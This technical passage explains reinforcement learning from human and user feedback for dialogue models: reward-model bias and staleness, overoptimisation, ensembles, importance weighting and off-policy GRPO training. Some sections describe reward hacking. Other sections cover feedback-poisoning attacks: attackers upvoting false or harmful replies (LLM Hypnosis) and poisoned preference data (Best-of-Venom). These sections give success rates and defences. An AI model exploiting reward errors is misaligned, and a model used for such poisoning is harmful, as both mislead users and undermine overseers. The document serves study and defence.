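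The pointwise loss depends only on differences between replies to the same conversation. Adding 5 to both scores in the example changes nothing, so a reply that scores 2 in one conversation is not necessarily better than a reply that scores 1 in another. Meta had this problem when it tried to find difficult prompts by selecting those with low average scores. Longer conversations scored systematically lower, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Nie and colleagues now choose prompts for which the model's candidate replies vary widely in score. Adding a small penalty on $(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$ during training also helps, because it pulls the average score of each pair towards zero.

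### Predicting what users will do

A user-signal model is a classifier that estimates how likely a user is to react in a certain way. It outputs a number $u(x,y)$, and training compares $\sigma(u)$ with what happened. If $s$ is 1 when the user reacted and 0 when the user did not,

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\big[s \log \sigma(u) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u))\big]$$

With $u = 1.5$, for example, the model gives an 82% chance that the user will continue. The loss is 0.20 if the user continues and 1.70 if the user stops.

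The formula looks almost the same as the pairwise loss, but the data differ. Both replies in a comparison follow the same conversation, so anything the conversation adds to both scores cancels out. A classifier is trained on one reply per conversation, so it can predict well from the topic or the user's mood while learning little about the reply.

Meta trained classifiers for five user signals: continuing within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences the main reward because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas Meta could control the quality and mix of the annotated pairs. They kept only the predictors for "continue" and "thumbs up", whose results mostly matched the preference model's. They did not optimise the policy directly against either predictor.

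The user signals had four biases. Users often skip the thumbs up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the classifier favours long answers over questions. On a support desk, this would penalise a question about the device, even if asking it led to more solved problems. Users also tend to vote at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier rewards flattery. The share of positive votes varies by activity, so the classifier can score a reply by recognising the activity, such as romantic role-play or an image request. The classifier also gives too much weight to how satisfied the user sounded in earlier turns.

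These problems and a failed release led Meta to use the two predictors only for selecting training data. This step, known as rejection sampling, applies best-of-$n$ to real users' messages, and the predictors help rank the replies. If the top reply passes a threshold, the next version learns to imitate it. A biased predictor can still favour the wrong reply, but only among the few the model has already written. Direct reinforcement learning would let the policy keep moving towards whatever the predictor overrates.

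### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Meta retrained its reward model as new annotations arrived. Nie and colleagues tested four successive pointwise models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each model was trained on all data up to its date. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model scored the annotator's choice higher, where chance is 0.5, with static annotation listed first and interactive second.

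| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
| 18 October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| 18 November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| 29 December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

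On batches from after its training date, a model's accuracy was between 0.555 and 0.619 for static pairs and between 0.500 and 0.546 for interactive pairs. The interactive figures are little better than guessing. Retraining restored the accuracy, raising it on the December batch from 0.619 to 0.742 for static pairs and from 0.546 to 0.669 for interactive pairs, with almost no loss on older batches.

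The September model already did badly on October's comparisons, and it did no worse on December's. If users' tastes were slowly drifting, its accuracy should have kept falling. It seems more likely that each batch differs in its own way, for instance in the conversations it covers or the models that wrote the replies. Nie and colleagues likewise conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

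The high accuracy figures for retrained models are less reassuring than they look, because they come from batches that contributed to training. In the next round, the policy writes new kinds of replies, and the reward model's accuracy on those is probably closer to its accuracy on an unseen batch.

Some of the low accuracy may come from the annotators. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. They trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all labels including contradictory ones, or on one random label per pair. They then tested each model against single random labels and against unanimous ones.

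| Pointwise model's training data | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of these data | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training seemed to achieve almost nothing when measured on single labels, but it added about four percentage points on unanimous ones. To see how this can happen, suppose each annotator independently picks the better reply 70% of the time. A perfect reward model would then match only 70% of single labels. All three annotators would pick the better reply in 34% of pairs and the worse one in 3%, so the perfect model would match 93% of unanimous labels.

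Although Meta could train on cheap, contradictory labels, it needed labels that annotators agreed on to measure progress. But unanimous pairs are easier to judge, so a high score on them does not show how well a model handles close calls. Nie and colleagues caution that questions of fact may require more agreement in the training data than questions of engagement do.

### Why a policy ends up exploiting the errors

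A reward model can be fairly accurate on average and still produce a bad dialogue policy. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded a bot for asking questions, among other things, and did nothing to keep it close to ordinary language, the bot asked only questions and made every one as long as possible. Researchers call this overoptimisation, meaning that the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

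The basic cause is selection. Let a reply's score be its true quality plus an independent error. Choosing the highest score favors replies that are good and also replies whose errors happen to be large. If quality and error are both normally distributed, and both average zero, the expected quality of a reply with score $\hat{r}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \hat{r}] = \hat{r} \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

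If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 replies has an expected score of about 2.5 but an expected quality of only 1.25, so half of the apparent gain is error.

In this simple model, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality falls only if the errors are worse than independent noise. This can happen, for example, when training moves the policy towards replies unlike any the annotators saw, where no feedback has corrected the reward model's predictions.

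Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two curves:

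$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The $a$ term describes the early gains, and the $b$ term describes the damage from optimizing too far. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gold score is 1.25 at the peak and falls to 1.16 at 60,000 samples.

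Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to results with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at about the same divergence.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so a safe KL limit for one method cannot be applied to the other.

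Methods without a separate reward model also suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for reply length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

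Bad habits can also come from the conversations used in training. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so that the reward could not depend on emojis directly, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the conversation history, because language models copy the style of earlier turns. The reward model may instead have favored an excited tone that tends to come with emojis. Removing emojis from the reward model's inputs was not enough, and Meta now also cleans up the conversations it trains on.

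### How much change the feedback can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all replies relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, no policy can gain more than

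$$\sigma_q \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. A policy that may diverge by at most $K$ cannot gain more than $\sigma_q\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect information about the quality of every reply. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

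If $p = 0.01$, 10,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 5.3 and a gain of at most $3.3\sigma_q$. A million comparisons support a divergence of about 9.9 and a gain of at most $4.5\sigma_q$. A hundred times more feedback therefore allows less than twice the divergence and raises the maximum gain by about 37%. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving the policy further adds no real quality in this model and only exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors.

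To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment clearly shows that returns diminish sharply but gives less evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

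The tests used best-of-$n$ and exponential reweighting, with no policy training and no human labels. The theory also assumes that learning about one reply reveals nothing about any other, but real reward models generalise. The formula is therefore more useful for judging how the KL limit should grow than for calculating it. In a retraining cycle, it suggests that a small batch of new comparisons justifies letting the policy move only slightly further. Meta's results on ageing suggest that old comparisons may be less informative than their number implies.

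### What several reward models can fix

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should remove some of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random starting point and data sample, then fine-tuned each five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On a dialogue task, models of the largest size averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

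The differences became clear under optimisation. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time, and disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of them. Test accuracy therefore cannot show which reward model will remain reliable once a policy is trained against it.

Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But every member had learned from the same preferences, and some errors appeared in all of them, so combining them did not remove these errors. Assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for quality still wrote too much.

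Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit with a formula. If $J$ reward models each have error variance $\sigma_e^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With independent errors, five models reduce the variance to 20% of its original value. At a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions about the errors, the ensemble overrates the best of $n$ replies by at most $\sqrt{2v \log n}$ on average, ignoring any constant offset for the prompt, where $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's error. For 16 replies, $\sigma_e = 1$ and a correlation of 0.5, this bound is 2.35 for one model, 1.82 for five and 1.67 for an unlimited number.

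Disagreement within the ensemble cannot warn operators about errors that all the models share. If all five models score flattering replies one point higher, the scores look the same whether those replies are better or all five models are wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two cases. Telling them apart requires an outside measure of quality, but that measure's own noise will look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. They suggest using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge.

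More recent experiments also show that ensembles are only a partial fix. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned school mathematics from the judgments of several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys alternatives to a full ensemble, including several output heads on one shared network, averaging the weights of separately trained reward models, and mixtures of specialised sub-models. These reduce computation or add variety, but they still learn from the same feedback. For a dialogue system, fresh human judgments of the newest policy's replies remain the most direct way to find an error that all the reward models share.

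### When users teach the system bad behaviour

Feedback can be dishonest as well as noisy or biased, because some users deliberately try to corrupt a system that learns from them. The best-known case is a 2016 Microsoft chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl. Within 24 hours of its release, it began sending sexual messages and praising Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it. Jaques and colleagues cite this case as a reason to train offline and test each new policy before releasing it to users.

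Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a less conspicuous attack that uses the feedback buttons. The attacker can only send messages and vote on the replies. They get the model to write a false or harmful answer some of the time and upvote it whenever it appears. When the operator next trains on user votes, the model becomes more likely to give that answer to everyone.

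The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 training examples, 10% of them from the attacker. The rate at which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only overall ability would have missed the attack.

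Results were more mixed when the model wrote its own answers. It produced a known security flaw in 60% of its answers to coding questions, but it repeated the invented facts only 16% of the time, even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. The effect was also much smaller when they used DPO instead of their main training method, with a shift of 11% on multiple-choice questions and false content in 5% of written answers.

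The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned examples all shifting the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback covers unrelated topics and does little to counteract them. If they are right, a popular service could be vulnerable even when most of its users are honest.

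Placing a reward model between the votes and the policy does not necessarily stop the attack. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested poisoned preference data meant to make a language model speak well or badly of a chosen entity. The more strongly the poison affected the reward model, the more it affected the language model, and this link strengthened over successive rounds of best-of-$n$ training. In the most extreme cases, the language model praised the entity in response to at least 95% of test prompts after three rounds. Negative opinions were harder to implant. The attacker in this study could insert whole comparisons into the training data, which ordinary users usually cannot do.

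Simple filters catch crude abuse but would miss a politely worded falsehood. Jaques and colleagues removed profanity, one-character replies and invalid inputs from their log, which reduced it from 46,061 to 45,179 pairs. Meta removes unsafe conversations and near-duplicate prompts, and limits any single character to 3% of the data. These steps mainly keep the data clean and varied, but they would also make it harder to flood the log with versions of the same message.

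Meta's reliance on annotators also provides protection, since an ordinary user's thumbs up affects only which replies enter the training set. For systems that learn directly from votes, Hillel and colleagues' results suggest limiting how many votes each account can cast on one topic, because adding more honest feedback does little to weaken an attack. An attacker with many accounts could get around that limit, so the operator would also need to look for groups of accounts that reward the same unusual claim.

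## Correcting for data that an older policy produced

The log contains replies in the proportions in which the old policy chose them, and the new policy will choose differently. Even with a perfect reward model, a plain average over the log therefore estimates how well the old policy does. Importance weights turn this average into an estimate for the new policy, but the estimate gets much noisier as conversations get longer.

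### Inverse propensity scoring

Take a single turn in state $s$, and let $\bar r(s,a)$ be the average reward for reply $a$. The new policy $\pi$ would earn $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\bar r(s,a)$. The log contains replies from the behaviour policy $\pi_0$, so we multiply and divide by its probabilities:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\bar r(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\,\bar r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}[\,w\,r\,], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

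The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's replies, which are in the log. We estimate the new policy's reward by multiplying each logged reward by its importance weight $w$ and taking the mean. The method is named for dividing by the logged probability, which is also called the "propensity".

Suppose the old policy sends reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and the new policy would send each half the time.

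| Reply | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

In 1,000 logged conversations, A appears 800 times with 400 successes, and B appears 200 times with 160 successes. The plain average is 0.56, which is the old policy's reward. The weighted average is $(400 \times 0.625 + 160 \times 2.5)/1000 = 0.65$. This equals the new policy's expected reward, $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8$, even though all the conversations came from the old policy.

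The same average can be a training objective, since a learner can adjust $\pi$ to increase it without collecting new conversations. Kachuee and colleagues train part of Alexa's router this way. Each routing decision is independent of the others, so each logged request needs only one weight.

### Why long conversations are harder

The weight of a conversation with several turns is the product of the weights of its replies. The estimate is still correct on average, but its precision depends on the mean squared weight. In the example, this is $0.8 \times 0.625^2 + 0.2 \times 2.5^2 = 1.5625$ for one turn and $1.5625^{10} \approx 87$ for ten independent turns with the same probabilities.

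A typical logged conversation has eight As, two Bs and a weight of only 0.15. Conversations with five or more Bs make up 3.3% of the log but 62% of the total weight. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a few conversations that happened to look like the new policy's.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this problem with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

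The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In the example, it is about 640 for 1,000 one-turn conversations and about 12 for 1,000 ten-turn conversations.

One improvement is to weight each reward only by the replies up to that turn, since later replies cannot have affected it. This reduces the mean squared weight for a reward at the second turn from 87 to 2.4. It does not help on a support desk where the only reward comes at the end of the conversation.

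The product has many more factors at the token level. If tokens are independent, a mean squared weight of 1.01 per token grows to 2.7 over 100 tokens and about 21,000 over 1,000.

### Clipping and doubly robust estimates

The usual remedy is to clip the weights, replacing $w$ with $\min(w, c)$. With $c = 2$, the weight of B falls from 2.5 to 2, and the mean squared weight falls from 1.56 to 1.11. The estimate also falls, from 0.65 to 0.57. The new policy then looks barely better than the old one (0.56), because clipping lowers the weight of B, which the new policy uses more often than the old one does.

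Dividing by the average weight corrects some of this bias. The clipped weights average 0.9 instead of 1, so the corrected estimate is $0.57/0.9 \approx 0.63$. An average far from 1 is also a warning sign, and Kachuee and colleagues check the average before they deploy a new router.

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model $\hat q(s,a)$ that predicts the reward of each reply:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a) + w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

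The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the second uses the log to correct it. If the model correctly predicts 0.5 for A but predicts 0.6 for B instead of 0.8, the first term is 0.55. On average, the logged Bs do 0.2 better than predicted, which adds $0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ and brings the estimate back to 0.65.

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. It also varies less, because the weights now multiply prediction errors instead of whole rewards. If each reward in the example is 0 or 1, the standard error over 1,000 conversations falls from 0.027 to 0.018. Clipping also does less harm. With $c = 2$, the estimate is 0.63. Kachuee and colleagues used plain inverse propensity scoring for simplicity but note that a doubly robust objective could replace it.

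### Replies that are missing from the log

All of this requires that the old policy could have sent every reply the new policy might send. Suppose the new policy would send A 40% of the time, B 30%, and a third reply, C, the remaining 30%. If the old policy never sent C, the log contains no example of C to weight. Inverse propensity scoring returns $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.44$, as if C always earned nothing. The true value could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.74.

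The average weight is now 0.7, which shows that 30% of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the log but not whether that behaviour is good. A doubly robust estimator would use the model's prediction for C, but the log has no outcomes that could correct it. If the old policy had sent C once in a thousand conversations, C's weight would be 300, so the estimate would depend on a few outcomes.

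Exploration therefore affects safety as well as learning, because an operator who trains a policy against a model's prediction about C first tests C for real on users.

### The clipped objective of PPO and GRPO

Training a language model uses the same ratio at token level. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects a batch of replies and then takes several update steps on it. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy at the start of those steps, $\pi_\theta$ the policy as it changes, and $h_t$ the text before token $y_t$. Training tries to increase

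$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

$A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. With that value, if a token had a probability of 0.10 under the older policy and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. If the advantage is negative, there is no further increase from lowering the probability below 0.08.

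This clipping is one-sided, so the objective still lowers the probability of a token with a negative advantage if updates to other tokens have raised it to 0.15. PPO therefore removes the incentive to go beyond the limit, but it does not guarantee that probabilities stay within it. A clipped token in PPO contributes no gradient, whereas a sample whose weight is clipped in inverse propensity scoring still counts, with a smaller weight.

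GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipped objective but calculates advantages without a separate value network. The model generates a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four replies receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others.

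A log of real conversations normally contains only one reply to each user message, so it lacks the groups of replies that GRPO compares. To use GRPO, the operator has to generate new replies to logged conversations and score them with a reward model. The operator then no longer has to weight the old replies, but training depends on how accurately the reward model scores the new ones.

Researchers disagree about whether the ratio should cover single tokens or whole replies. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a token-level ratio corrects the choice of a token given the preceding text, but not the probability of that text. A sequence-level ratio corrects both, but has the much higher variance described above. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) finds that the two versions are unbiased, but for different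 quantities. If every token ratio in a 200-token reply is 1.01, the sequence-level ratio is their product, about 7.3. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, uses their geometric mean instead, which is 1.01. This makes long and short replies comparable, but the mean is not the exact importance weight.

### Three policies in one update

Large training systems often need to track three policies: the one that generates the samples, the one at the start of the update, and the one that the update is changing. In the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, these are called the rollout, proximal and current policies. *QaRL* (2026) traces the idea of separating the first two to a 2022 method called decoupled PPO.

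Nie and colleagues use all three in Meta's version of GRPO. Ignoring the average over samples, the objective to increase is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}A,\ \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon\right)A\right) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first ratio corrects for the policy $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ that generated the sample, while the second measures how far the current update has moved the policy. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the system generated it, 0.12 at the start of the update, and 0.13 now. The update has raised the probability by only 8%, which is within the 20% limit, but a single ratio against the generating policy would be 1.3, so clipping would block the token.

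The formula also contains a fourth policy, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Meta uses a moving average of earlier checkpoints for this, so the KL penalty limits how far the trained policy moves from a slowly changing reference.

The first ratio covers only the final reply that Meta's model writes during training, not the earlier turns of the stored conversation.

### When on-policy training is off-policy

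Long replies are slow to generate, and waiting for the slowest one in each batch leaves expensive hardware idle. Asynchronous systems therefore continue training while replies are being generated. By the time a reply reaches the trainer, the policy has changed. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that a batch can then mix samples from several earlier versions. In the system Huang and colleagues used, the generator can receive new weights partway through a reply, so different versions of the policy can write different parts of it.

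Training can be off-policy even without any delay. Most systems generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and calculate updates with different software, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, even with identical model weights, the two could assign very different probabilities to the same token. In extreme cases, one gave a token a probability of 1 and the other gave it 0.

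*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Generation and training software add numbers in different orders, and the order can also change with batch size. To isolate the effect of this mismatch, the researchers built a generator whose probabilities matched the trainer's exactly.

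It then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, taking one update per batch so that no sample was out of date. With ordinary generation software, performance began to decline after step 280. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the reward on separate test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact generator, the training reward reached 0.753 and the test reward reached 0.534. Only the generation software differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that numerical mismatch can ruin training by itself.

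GRPO's clipping did not solve the problem. The study tested two ways of obtaining the old probabilities for a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Source of the old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Exact generator, so both sources agree | Stayed around 0.93 |
| Training software recalculates it | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to nearly 0 after step 1,665 |
| Generation software reports it | Fell to about 0.4 without collapsing further |

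Recalculating the probabilities with the training software puts the wrong policy in the denominator, because the generator chose the tokens. Using the generator's own probabilities fixes the denominator, but the update still improves the policy as the training software calculates it, which may not improve what the generator writes. In a separate check on the first ten training steps, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one their advantages indicated, compared with none with the exact generator.

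A rise in the estimated KL divergence is the usual warning sign, but in the first of these failures, with recalculated probabilities, the estimate stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

Average differences can also hide a few tokens whose probabilities differ greatly between the generator and the trainer. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that collapses often began with one or a few such tokens in a reply. A token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generator and about 0.01 in the trainer, while the rest of the reply differed by about 0.001 on average. The developers capped or discarded samples with extreme probability ratios to keep such tokens out of training.

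*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* recommends truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the ratio of the training program's probability to the generator's, up to a cap. This requires the probabilities that the generator actually used, and Yao and colleagues had to modify vLLM because it did not return them directly. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to make the two programs' arithmetic agree. It also warns that asynchronous training can amplify the mismatch. An operator that serves users a compressed version of the model would have the same mismatch in its logged data, and should record the compressed model's probabilities.

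### How old the data can be

Most experiments that vary the age of the data use mathematics problems, which a program can mark. That makes it easier to isolate the effect of stale data, but it leaves out users, reward models and changing topics.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models with ordinary GRPO, varying the learning rate and the number of updates before the generator received new weights. The table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

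| Updates between new weights | Rate $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the interval and the learning rate. Every run with a product of at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate only doubled the time until collapse. Several of these runs improved before collapsing, so a rising reward did not show that a run was stable.

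The collapse times are approximate because Song and colleagues could record a collapse only when the generator received new weights. With an interval of 32, the earliest time they could record was 32. They also ran most settings only once, although three repeats at that interval gave the same times. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed after twice as many updates at each of the three higher rates, so the limits need to be measured separately for each system.

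In a retraining cycle, the interval is the whole round. If the same rule held far outside the tested range, a round of 1,000 updates would need a learning rate of about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ to stay in the stable region. This is a rough extrapolation from GRPO without extra corrections, but it shows why a learner cannot keep training on one log as if the data were fresh.

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, found that training tolerated old data much better. They trained models on replies that were at least 256 updates old. The table gives average percentage scores on eight sets of mathematics problems. "Fresh" replies were up to three updates old.

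| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, old | GSPO, old | M2PO, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | — | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | — | 52.6 |

GRPO scored between 2.6 and 10.6 points lower when trained on old data. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the drop to clipping. Older data produced larger ratios, so GRPO clipped more tokens, and it tended to clip those where the model was uncertain and had the most to learn. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of clipped tokens rose from 0.05% to 1.22%. Removing clipping gave much better results at first, sometimes as good as with fresh data, but training eventually collapsed.

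M2PO averages $(\log \rho)^2$ over the tokens that clipping could affect and drops the most extreme ones until the average is below 0.04. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. For example, log ratios of 0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, but their squares average 0.25. For the largest model, M2PO dropped only 0.06% of tokens.

M2PO recovered nearly all of the lost performance, but the comparison slightly overstates every method's performance because Zheng and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same problems they used for the final score. Some of M2PO's advantage over GRPO trained on fresh data may also come from better clipping in general rather than better use of old data. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that a later method, which accounts for the probability of the text before each token, beat M2PO by 1.4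 points in one off-policy test.

Huang and colleagues found that capping sequence-level weights at 8 delayed collapse longer than the other clipping and discarding methods they tried, but training on mathematics still collapsed when replies could be ten steps old. The effective sample size fell first, then KL divergence jumped and accuracy dropped. The same correction failed with a delay of only two steps on a harder task that required the model to use tools over several turns.

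Their remedy, VCPO, makes smaller updates when few samples carry most of the weight. It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to its normal on-policy value, so a fall to one ninth of that value cuts the rate to a third. It also subtracts a baseline $b$ from the rewards, chosen to reduce the variance of the update:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2\,R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

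Here $R_i$ is the reward for reply $i$, and $\|g_i\|$ is the size of the gradient of that reply's log-probability. The replies that could change the model most therefore influence the baseline most.

| Task | Maximum delay | Score, no delay | Score, VCPO | GPU hours, no delay | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 steps | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 10 steps | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
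| Mathematics with tools | 2 steps | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

In another test, VCPO stayed stable with a delay of 128 steps. The tool-use test is the most relevant to dialogue because it involves several turns, but its delay was small.

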